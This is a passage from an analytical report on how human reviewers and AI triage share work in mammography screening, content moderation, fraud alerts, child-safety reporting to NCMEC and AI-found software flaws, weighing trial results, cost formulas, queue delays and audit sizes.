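The trial did establish *non-inferiority*, meaning the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, so the method passed. A 20% increase would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Before they saw any data, the researchers had to decide whether that risk was tolerable in exchange for cutting the number of readings by nearly half.

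The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), fewer were larger than 20 mm (38 against 48), and fewer belonged to the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity goes up when screening catches a cancer that would otherwise have become an interval cancer, but also when it finds one that would have stayed silent for many years, or for life. The AI group had 76 more cancers found by screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have reached 78.4%, and the rise would have been more than two thirds as large.

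That leaves about 65 additional diagnoses in the AI group. Some may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers found a round early, which is the purpose of screening, and some may be *overdiagnosis*, finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive cancers of the milk ducts (three in each group), which is reassuring. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, 100 against 67. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that her team plans to study the next screening round. If the AI found cancers early, there should be fewer to find in that round.

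### How much of this was the routing

The AI also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or above and gave each spot a score. Radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on. They could see the examination's overall score from the start, and they were told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists and call the effect "a beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare in a batch of images should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that it is more common should miss fewer cancers. The same knowledge could also make radiologists careless with low scores. Screening found 31 lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the control group. This difference is worth watching,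 though it could easily be due to chance.

Routing gave more than nine in ten women one reader instead of two and gave nobody an extra reader, so it can hardly explain why more cancers were found. The marks, the visible scores and the recall instruction are more likely causes. Because no group in the trial had routing without them, doctors may have missed some cancers through having fewer second readings, while the marks helped them find more than enough others to make up for the loss. A hospital that copied only the routing could not count on getting the same results.

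Other trials are consistent with this interpretation, but they differ in too many ways to prove it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Detection rose by 4%, far less than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the software or from the information their radiologists had while reading the mammograms. Lång's team is now running the same AI on the control group's images to compare how radiologists performed on low-risk and high-risk images with and without AI support.

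The radiologists used their own judgement when the program flagged women as extra-high risk. They recalled 38.9% of the 655 women it flagged and judged the other 400 or so healthy. Doctors in other experiments have made mistakes by following faulty AI advice, so this independence may depend on experience and on how the program presents its advice.

### Risk and doubt

Transpara's score estimates how likely an image is to show cancer, and MASAI had two doctors instead of one read the images with the highest scores. The AI judges of text in the previous section sent on the cases they were least sure about. In screening, these two policies overlap more than it might seem, because cancer is so rare. Even if all 338 cancers found in the AI group had been among the 3,800 women who scored 10, 91% of those women would have had no cancer that screening could find. "Normal" is therefore the more likely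 verdict for almost every image, and the higher the risk of cancer, the more likely that verdict is to be wrong.

When the program rates an image as almost certainly cancerous, a policy of reviewing doubtful cases would leave it unreviewed, while a policy of reviewing high-risk cases would give it the most attention. The program's estimate can also be uncertain. An estimated 2% chance of cancer may be based on thousands of similar training images or on very few.

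Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC, an early system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading and when to rely on a clinician's. In one example, it reduced false positives by 25% on a large existing set of UK mammograms, but the settings were hypothetical.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands that separated risk from uncertainty more directly. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer in each examination and how uncertain that estimate was. When the uncertainty was low, the AI's verdict of "normal" or "recall" stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test them.

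The AI's predictions were certain for 38% of examinations. The combined method would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, against 6.7 for two radiologists, with almost the same number of recalls. Cancer was about as common among the examinations with certain predictions (9.8 per 1,000) as among the others (8.6 per 1,000), so the uncertainty reflected something other than cancer risk. Certain predictions were also more accurate. Given one image with cancer and one without, the AI ranked them correctly 96% of the time when its predictions were certain and 87% when they were not.

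Unlike MASAI, this method would have left about a fifth of the decisions to recall a woman to the AI alone. That is a drawback because, as Verboom notes, most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The study was also retrospective, so no radiologist worked this way.

### Images that no doctor reads

The largest study of AI in screening is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women in Germany (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The AI labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal", but two radiologists still read them. If a radiologist passed one of the most suspicious images as normal, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI than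 without.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it for the images labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest. This would have distorted an unadjusted comparison, so the result relies on a statistical correction.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images that the AI labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. However, 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 examinations with that label in the AI group would have been missed. To find them, the radiologists also recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. Reading one of these examinations took 39 seconds on average, so reading them all twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each cancer found. A health service needs these figures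 to estimate the value of review, but they leave out any cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed. PRAIM had not yet counted interval cancers.

MASAI probably saved less than 44% of reading hours, because the readings it removed were of lower-risk images, which the German timings suggest are quicker to read. In the German study, examinations without the "normal" label took 67 seconds on average, so skipping the 59% of examinations in the AI group that had the label would save only about 46% of reading time.

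A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested leaving low-risk examinations to the AI alone. It applied two methods in parallel to 31,301 women. One was standard double reading, so two radiologists still read every woman's images. In the other, the AI classed low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second method needed 63.6% less work and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it would have recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the trial used the same version of Transpara as in Sweden.

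### One country and one round

MASAI is the best evidence that a risk score can save reviewers' time without measured harm, but it comes only from Sweden. Hernström and colleagues note that the Swedish programme recalls few women even without AI, and that the trial used one make of X-ray machine and one company's AI. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) adds that less experienced readers might get different results and that the trial covered only one screening round.

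The radiologists may also have changed how they worked during the trial. They found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists grew used to the AI and perhaps came to trust it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and their radiologists will have years to form such habits.

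## Content moderation and fraud alerts: dividing a fixed number of reviews

In the Swedish screening trial, the risk scores determined how many readings the radiologists did, whereas social networks and banks usually have a fixed number of reviewers for the day and must choose which cases they review. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

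### A second model that predicts the first one's mistakes

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a moderation system they built from two models. A language model decides whether a text or video belongs to a category such as hate or violence. A second, much simpler model estimates the probability that this decision is right. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the decision stands. Otherwise, a reviewer decides.

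The language model must answer with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, or 3 if the definition is inconclusive. The second model, which Bachar and colleagues trained on cases with known answers, uses the probabilities of the possible digits, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the answer was a 2 or a 3. Having the language model reason step by step before answering raised its confidence and worsened its calibration, so they left this variant out of the results.

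The digits 2 and 3 also determine what happens next. A 2 might mean a frame is blurred or the transcript lacks context, and the case goes to a senior reviewer. A 3 means the rule does not settle the case, so the rule's writers should change it or engineers should retrain the model. For example, if a rule on alcohol doesn't say whether it covers cooking with wine, senior reviewers could spend hours on such videos and still disagree. Adding one sentence to the rule would settle them all. Fewer than 5% of cases received either answer. Removing the two signals made the system's choices worse, most visibly with two small Gemini models, but Bachar and colleagues did not test whether senior reviewers or new rules resolved the cases.

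They tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025. On English texts judged by GPT-4o-mini, the second model had an AUROC of 0.93 (the chance that a right verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one), compared with 0.84 for the best single signal from the token probabilities. With GPT-4o, the probabilities alone reached 0.90, and the second model added almost nothing. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the second model raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

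### A caught error counted twice

Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. They price a review as the reviewer's time at an hourly wage, and an error as the business a company expects to lose when customers leave because of mistakes it missed. They don't include harm to the people who see a post, which may be why an error costs little more than a review.

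At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer is worth paying only when the chance of error exceeds 64%, so the system should accept every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.36. Bachar and colleagues' printed formula gives a different threshold. It compares with a plain count as follows, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error.

| Outcome | Printed formula | Plain count |
|---|---|---|
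| Right verdict accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict accepted | *L* | *L* |
| Right verdict escalated | *c* | *c* |
| Wrong verdict escalated | *c* − *L* | *c* |

The last row subtracts *L* because the reviewer has prevented an error, but an escalated error already avoids the *L* in the second row, so the formula appears to count the benefit twice. Under this formula, accepting a verdict with confidence *p* has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, and escalating it has an expected loss of *c* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Escalation has the lower expected loss when the chance of error exceeds 32%, which puts the confidence threshold at 0.68 instead of 0.36. Bachar and colleagues set their actual thresholds by trying values between 0.35 and 0.70 on separate data, and the best was usually near 0.5.

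This makes a large difference to the reported savings. The English test set for GPT-4o-mini contained 150 errors, which would cost $127 if nobody reviewed anything. An error therefore costs about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents. The system escalated 148 verdicts, so the reviews alone should cost about $80, yet the reported total is $38. The formula implies that the reviewers must have caught about 100 of the errors. Together, the reviews and the 50 missed errors would cost just under $123, about $4 less than having no reviewers. For the other six language models tested on these texts, the same calculation gives a total at or above $127.

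The second model is still better at choosing cases. Escalating by the gap between the two highest token probabilities would have taken 331 reviews to catch about 103 errors. A company that has already hired its reviewers cares mainly about this ranking, so the result is good for that company. The results don't show that hiring reviewers pays at this price.

Bachar and colleagues report that the trends hold at other cost ratios, but their figures can't all be correct. On the English texts, every language model's total cost is higher when a review costs 0.4 of an error than when it costs 0.64, although lowering the cost of reviewing the same cases cannot raise the total. A yes-or-no verdict that is probably wrong can also be reversed without the cost of a review. If "yes" has a 36% chance of being right, "no" has a 64% chance. When a review costs 0.64 of an error, only the inconclusive answers,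 which have no opposite, could be worth a reviewer's time.

### A daily limit for each analyst

A bank with several fraud analysts must also decide who gets which alert. If it sends every alert to the analyst most likely to judge it correctly, one analyst could receive them all. Alves and colleagues therefore limit how many cases each analyst gets from each batch, such as one working day's cases. A monthly limit would not be enough, since an analyst could stay within it and still get more alerts in one day than they could review.

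Their system has three parts. One model estimates the probability that an application for a bank account is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to decide the case correctly, and it can learn this even if only one analyst reviewed each past case. Training for both models gives more weight to costly errors. A solver then assigns the whole batch to maximize the total probability of correct decisions while keeping everyone within their limit.

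Assigning a batch of alerts together can change who gets each one. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each take one more alert. Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first correctly and a 90% chance with the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that assigns alerts in order gives the first to Ana, the better analyst, which leaves the second for Ben. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.55, but it rises to 1.80 if Ben takes the first alert and Ana the second.

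Alves and colleagues tested the system on a public set of one million artificial applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised the alerts. Nine simulated analysts and the fraud model each received about a tenth of them. The system cut the average cost of errors by 8.4% and significantly outperformed an earlier method for teams of experts in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost almost 90 times as much as a false alarm, it did no better than assigning alerts at random. The shares were set in advance, so the experiment shows who should get which alert but not how many alerts people should see.

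Researchers simulate analysts because records of real decisions are scarce. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) say they know of only two suitable public datasets, one of 4,374 X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets. They created 50 simulated fraud analysts, including some that rely heavily on the computer's score and some that reject older applicants too often. Other researchers can use these analysts to test their own systems under different daily review limits and absence rates.

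Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when each reviewer has a limited capacity, the best assignment gives each case to the reviewer with the highest probability of being right after subtracting a penalty specific to that reviewer. If a senior reviewer has a probability of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.10, and a colleague has a probability of 0.88 and no penalty, the colleague gets the case because 0.88 is higher than 0.85. The penalty is a shadow price like the newspaper's, except that each reviewer has a separate one.

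Nobody knows in advance the right penalty for sending a case to each reviewer, so the system of Wu and colleagues adjusts the penalties as it assigns cases. A reviewer's penalty rises with each case they receive and falls a little with each case that goes to someone else. In tests with two decision-makers, this consistently beat random assignment with the same shares of work. Most of the decision-makers were computer models, but one experiment used a person's labels for distorted photographs. The method assumes that the right answer becomes known soon after each decision, which is seldom true of fraud.

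### When the queue grows

Delays depend on when cases arrive as well as on how many there are. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random moments, one reviewer takes them in turn, and review times vary at random around an average. If *S* is the average review time and *u* is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

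*S*/(1 − *u*).

When a moderator is busy 80% of the time, the average wait for a decision, including the review itself, is 5 times the review time. At 95% it is 20 times. A moderator who needs three minutes per post can review 20 an hour. If 16 posts arrive each hour, a post takes 15 minutes on average to get a decision. If 19 arrive, it takes an hour, so three more posts an hour make the delay four times as long. This happens because a moderator can't use the idle minutes of a quiet spell to review posts that arrive in the next rush. Several moderators who share one queue have shorter delays, but these also climb steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

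A harmful post usually stays visible while it waits for review, so escalating one post prolongs the harm done by others that must wait longer. Lykouris and Weng account for this in their escalation rule. They estimate the loss from letting the computer alone decide what to do with a post, over the whole time that people would be likely to see it, and multiply this loss by a weight. The system escalates the post only if the result is larger than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. For example, it escalates a post with a weighted loss of 12 only if fewer than 12 posts of that type are in the queue. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a post from the type with the most waiting, after adjusting for how long that type takes to review.

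A fixed threshold sends too many posts to reviewers during a rush, and in quiet hours it leaves them idle while the computer makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng compare policies with an ideal one that has the same limited capacity. If posts stay visible for 100 times as long, the shortfall against this ideal from using only the computer, or only people, can grow 100 times, while the upper limit they prove for their own rule's shortfall grows only 10 times. Their simulations also favour the rule. They assume that a reviewer always sees how harmful a post is, so their model covers delay but not reviewers' mistakes.

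### Errors that reviewers can fix, and tired reviewers

If nearly every case in the queue contains an error, counting the errors that reviewers catch no longer shows whether the queue is well chosen. This happened in the experiment described earlier, in which Park and colleagues compared ranking by risk with ranking by the value of a review. With enough reviews for 20% of the answers, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by value left 60.0%. No method could have left less than 60% unreviewed, because there were 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers.

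The rankings differed only in how many of the reviewed errors were fixable. If unfixable errors are counted as still present, 88.1% of errors remained after the ranking by risk and 71.6% after the ranking by value. When only 5% of the answers were wrong, the ranking by value still left a smaller share of errors, 55.1% compared with 63.2%.

The benefit depends on the scores Park and colleagues chose for how fixable each type of error is. When they raised the two components of each score by 0.2, ranking by value left 88.8%, slightly worse than ranking by risk. When they changed the components at random by up to 0.3, ranking by value did better in 84% of trials. They used a fixed rule instead of human reviewers to determine which errors counted as corrected.

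The chance that a reviewer corrects an error may also fall during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, designed a system that accounts for this when choosing which cases to send to a reviewer. Their simulated reviewer's accuracy improves over the first few cases, holds steady for a while and then declines towards a minimum. Only cases sent to the reviewer add to the fatigue, and the reviewer starts each session rested. The system learns by trial and error when to use the reviewer, within limits on the total number of cases it can send.

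On four sets of images, the system's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. When the reviewer tired quickly, the advantage was 4 to 5 points. These gains are plausible, but they come from simulations in which the reviewer's accuracy follows the kind of curve the system was built to handle. Apart from the effect of fatigue, every image is also equally hard for the simulated reviewer.

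In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. Their system again did best, but the task was to classify images of colon tissue, and the reviewer was still a simulation that followed the radiologists' curve. It is an open question whether a system can track a real moderator's fatigue from the number of cases alone, since some cases are far more tiring than others. A later section describes experiments that measure how people's attention declines.

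### Verdicts that nobody checks

All these methods depend on knowing how often the automated judge is wrong, but escalation alone reveals this only for the doubtful verdicts that reviewers see. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the system's choices determine which cases get a correct answer. The problem also affects rejected applications in fraud detection, since a bank that turns someone away never finds out whether they would have been an honest customer.

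The second model in the moderation system could have the same problem. Its original training included cases that the language model found easy. If a company later retrained it only on escalated cases, the new data would include no evidence about the verdicts the second model accepts, and new kinds of mistakes could go through with high confidence for months.

Random audits provide the missing evidence, and the number needed depends on the question. Suppose 1% of the newspaper's confident verdicts are wrong. The probability that *n* random audits include at least one error is

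1 − 0.99^*n*

which passes 95% at *n* = 299. So if 299 audits find no error at all, the newspaper can be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%. If they find one error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%. A useful estimate takes many more audits.

| What the newspaper wants to know | Audits needed | Days at 50 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there are any errors, if the rate is 1% | 299 | 6 |
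| The rate to within half a percentage point | about 1,500 | 30 |
| The rate to within a fifth of a point | about 9,500 | 190 |

Fifty audits a day would take up an eighth of the moderators' 400 reviews. Each audit prevents a loss of 0.1 but would replace the review of a doubtful joke, which prevents a loss of 2, so the audits would add 95 a day to the newspaper's losses. The decline from 99% to 97% accuracy considered earlier would add 1,800 a day, about as much as nineteen days of audits. The audits are therefore worthwhile even if such a decline is rare.

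Measuring a 1% error rate also requires very accurate reviewers. Suppose the moderators notice 60% of wrong verdicts and overturn 3% of right ones. They would report an error rate of about 3.6% when the true rate is 1%, and most of the verdicts they overturned would have been right. A second reviewer should therefore check every overturned verdict. This adds little work because few verdicts are overturned, but it does not recover the errors that the first reviewer missed.

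A simple random sample is likely to miss rare, serious errors. If one clear comment in 10,000 gives out a home address, this costs the newspaper about 450 a day at the stakes used earlier, but it would need to audit about 30,000 clear comments to be 95% sure of finding one. It would do better to sample more heavily from comments that contain numbers or street names, and then correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

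Audits can also show how good the reviewers are. Alves and colleagues warn that if a system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse than those of colleagues who get easier ones. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make the comparison fair and provide new data about each person's strengths.

Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed part of the reviewers' time for such labelling, because the number of posts varies and the reserved time may be badly needed during a rush. They propose instead to escalate a post to learn from it when the computer is unsure whether posts of that type should stay up. The queue holds at most one such post at a time, and it goes to the front. This improves the computer's decisions efficiently, but because the system picks these posts for their uncertainty, reviewing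 them does not show the error rate of the confident verdicts.

Random audits can wait, so the newspaper could draw them from the whole day's comments and give them to moderators whenever the queue is empty. At 80% utilisation, a team that can review 400 comments a day has time for about 80 audits without delaying any escalated comments, as long as the moderators don't need that time to rest.

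## Child-safety reports that arrive faster than people can read them

The moderators and fraud analysts in the previous section work for the organisation that decides which cases to send them. When American companies report suspected child sexual abuse, they send the cases to people outside the company, who can't control how many arrive. A company that skips its own review saves money but leaves the work to the people who receive its reports.

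### From the platform to the police

Detection usually starts with known files. A program calculates a fingerprint of each upload, called a *hash*, and compares it with the fingerprints of files that people have already identified. New material has no match, so some platforms also use a classifier, which estimates the probability that an image is illegal. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes a system with both methods and a child safety team that makes the reports. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff check everything its software flags. Runway made 516 reports in 2025.

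Federal law requires companies to report offences against children that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. NCMEC tries to work out how urgent each report is and where the offence took place, then makes the report available to the police. About 77% of reports concern users outside the United States. Many of the others go to regional police teams called Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives the year's report volumes.

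| Reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports received | 21.3 million |
| From members of the public | 170,000 |
| From Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Traced to a particular US state | 1.9 million |
| Escalated as urgent | more than 53,000 |

Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total, an average of over three million each. NCMEC escalated about one report in 400 because it was urgent or a child was in imminent danger. It found these through warnings from the companies, internal alerts and its staff's reading. The figure therefore excludes any urgent reports that NCMEC missed among the other 21 million.

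Software already saves NCMEC's analysts much repeated work. Companies sent 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, but only 21.2 million were unique. Once an analyst has labelled a file, the software recognises later copies, so analysts can concentrate on newer material, where a child may still be in danger. They labelled 14.6 million files during the year.

NCMEC also shares fingerprints of confirmed files with 78 companies, which can use them to scan their own services. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the shared list. This much review is justified, though it would be excessive for a single report, because one wrong entry could produce false matches on dozens of platforms for years.

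### Reports that investigators cannot use

More than 10% of the companies' reports in 2025, or over two million, did not contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC names twelve companies, including Amazon AI Services, Zoom and xAI, that left out this information in more than half their reports. When a report lacks a location, NCMEC can make it available to federal agencies but can't refer it to the local police who should handle it.

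The 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services came from scans of AI training data and contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. They made up nearly three quarters of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC linked to generative AI, so that total is a poor measure of how often people misuse AI tools. NCMEC warns companies whose reports consistently lack substance, and says reports from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

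In February 2026, investigators testified at New Mexico's trial against Meta that many of the tips they received from the company were "junk". Meta defended its cooperation with the police and said that it helps NCMEC prioritise reports. NCMEC's report supports part of this defence, crediting Meta with helping to fund or develop the software that police use to receive and sort cases. Meta is also not among the twelve companies whose reports mostly lacked a location. But a report with the correct location can still describe nothing that the police can investigate. The investigators were describing their own caseloads, so settling the dispute would require a count of how many of Meta's reports led to an investigation.

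### Why it matters whether a person has looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Courts generally allow a police officer to view a file without a warrant if a company employee has already viewed it, because the officer learns nothing new. If only a program has examined the file, the officer may be the first person to see it, and that can count as a new search.

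In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had stopped an email because one of its four attachments matched a known file. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled that NCMEC was a governmental body or acted as the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search. The limits on police searches therefore applied to NCMEC, even though it is a private nonprofit.

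*United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerned four email attachments that Google's software had matched to known files. Google's staff had viewed the known files but not Wilson's copies. Google reported the attachments automatically, NCMEC passed them on unopened, and a police officer viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers the western states, ruled that the officer had needed a warrant.

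Appeals courts disagree on this point. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth in 2020 allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant, because a match made the contents almost certain. The Second Circuit agreed with *Wilson* in 2024 but still admitted the evidence, since the officers had acted in good faith. Even the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' reasoning is hard to extend to a classifier, because it gives only the probability that a new file is illegal and doesn't link it to a file that somebody has seen, as a hash match does.

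The rule therefore causes the most trouble with new material. If a known file arrives unviewed, NCMEC's software can recognise it and attach the existing label without anyone opening it. A new file has no label, and NCMEC generally won't open it if nobody at the company has. The police must then judge its urgency from the account details and whatever else the company wrote, even though new files are the most likely to involve a child who is still in danger.

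### Who pays for a skipped review

Suppose a platform's classifier flags 1,000 new images, of which 300 are illegal. If a reviewer needs three minutes per image, checking them all takes 50 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the platform sends 300 reports, and the police can open every file immediately. If the platform skips the review, it sends 1,000 reports. If each warrant takes two hours' work, the police would need 2,000 hours to open all the files, and would spend 1,400 of those hours on harmless images.

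These figures are invented, and one warrant can sometimes cover several files. A police force with too few officers would also seek warrants for only some of the reports and leave the rest unopened, so some cases would be delayed and others would never be investigated.

The newspaper's rule for escalating comments doesn't account for this kind of consequence. Under that rule, nobody should check a file that almost certainly matches a known one, because a reviewer would hardly ever find an error. But here a review is useful even when it confirms the software's verdict, since it may allow the police to open the file without a warrant. The platform pays the reviewer, although the police get the benefit. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers also risk harm to their mental health from seeing large amounts of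 this material. That risk gives companies a better reason than money to keep people away from it.

The penalties also give platforms a strong reason to report files they are unsure about. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, a platform with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report and up to $1 million for a later one. A useless report made in good faith carries no comparable fine, so platforms have little reason to spend time investigating a doubtful file before reporting it. The fines do not apply to honest oversights, which weakens the incentive to report everything, but the law does not reward platforms for withholding doubtful reports.

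The same Act extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking and online enticement. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC thinks the new figure more realistically reflects how many children are trafficked online. That may well be right, because companies previously had no duty to report these cases. But a duty backed by fines would also produce more doubtful reports, and the totals do not show how much of the increase came from them.

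Congress could not easily solve the problem by ordering platforms to search for this material and review it. A company that searches on the government's orders may become the government's agent, and its searches could then need a warrant. The law therefore requires companies to report the material they find, but not to look for it.

### What a more precise classifier can do

A platform can reduce the work at every later stage by raising the precision of its flags (the share that are correct). In November 2026 OpenAI released a new, free classifier to organisations it approves. OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by its users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about the same number of illegal ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely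 to be correct, since 1/0.52 is about 1.9.

Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images, of which 250 are illegal. The new one flags 520 and finds the same 250, so precision rises from 25% to 48%, and reviewers see 270 harmless images instead of 750. By the queue formula given earlier, a reviewer who was busy 95% of the time would now be busy 49% of the time, and the average time to a decision would drop from 20 times the length of a review to about twice. If, as OpenAI estimates, 48% of the flags can be removed with almost no loss of true finds, then at least nearly half of the old tool's flags must have been wrong.

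Other platforms may not get the same precision, because it depends on the *base rate*, the share of all images that are illegal. If a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000, 47% of its flags will be right on a service where one image in 1,000 is illegal. On a service where one in 100,000 is illegal, fewer than 1% will be right. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) also warns that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, helped launch the actual classifier.

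Early results vary, partly because the testers measured different things. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an AI company, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new illegal material, while one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban. According to ROOST, an organisation that wants the classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This should discourage small platforms from sending unreviewed flags, but platforms that can review images may not review all of them.

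Higher precision doesn't help with the images a classifier misses. OpenAI published test results for the new classifier, which Rodriguez and colleagues describe as a first for this kind of tool. It flagged 61.3% of illegal images tagged as showing a Black child, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high for Black children. If the test images resemble those the classifier sees in use, Black children are less likely to get help, and human review of the flags can't correct this because reviewers never see the missed images. Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom works at ROOST, praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and add that other developers' classifiers may be no better, since those developers publish no such figures.

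A platform could use some of the time it saves to lower the threshold for flagging an image, which would find more illegal images but also raise more false alarms. It could also use the time to review files that it now reports without anyone looking at them. Either would help more children than cutting the number of reviewers.

### AI-found flaws in software

Software security has a similar backlog without the legal complications. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use AI models to find security flaws. Anthropic reports some of them to the maintainers of open-source programs, who have to check each report and write a fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck: by November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another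 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that total findings grew by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

The figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 flaws with a published fix, including those 217. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws it lists as reported, instead of about 4%. *Glasswing* also notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws. Even so, maintainers have not yet fixed most of the reported flaws.

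Anthropic said in October that its scans of open-source software had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and that it had manually reviewed about 6,000, because it had too few people to check the rest. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. Outside security firms had judged 94.2% of 6,376 findings to be valid, but that figure counts duplicates as valid and covers only about a sixth of all findings. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a decision.

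Those 34 reports concern one program and may not be typical, but they show how much checking a maintainer may have to do to find a flaw worth fixing. Severity ratings may not be much help in deciding where to start. In one comparison that KIberblick cites, Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. NCMEC can ask companies for better reports, but it can't limit what it receives in the same way, because federal law requires the companies to keep sending them.

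## Threats of violence in ChatGPT: when reviewers see the case and still decide not to act

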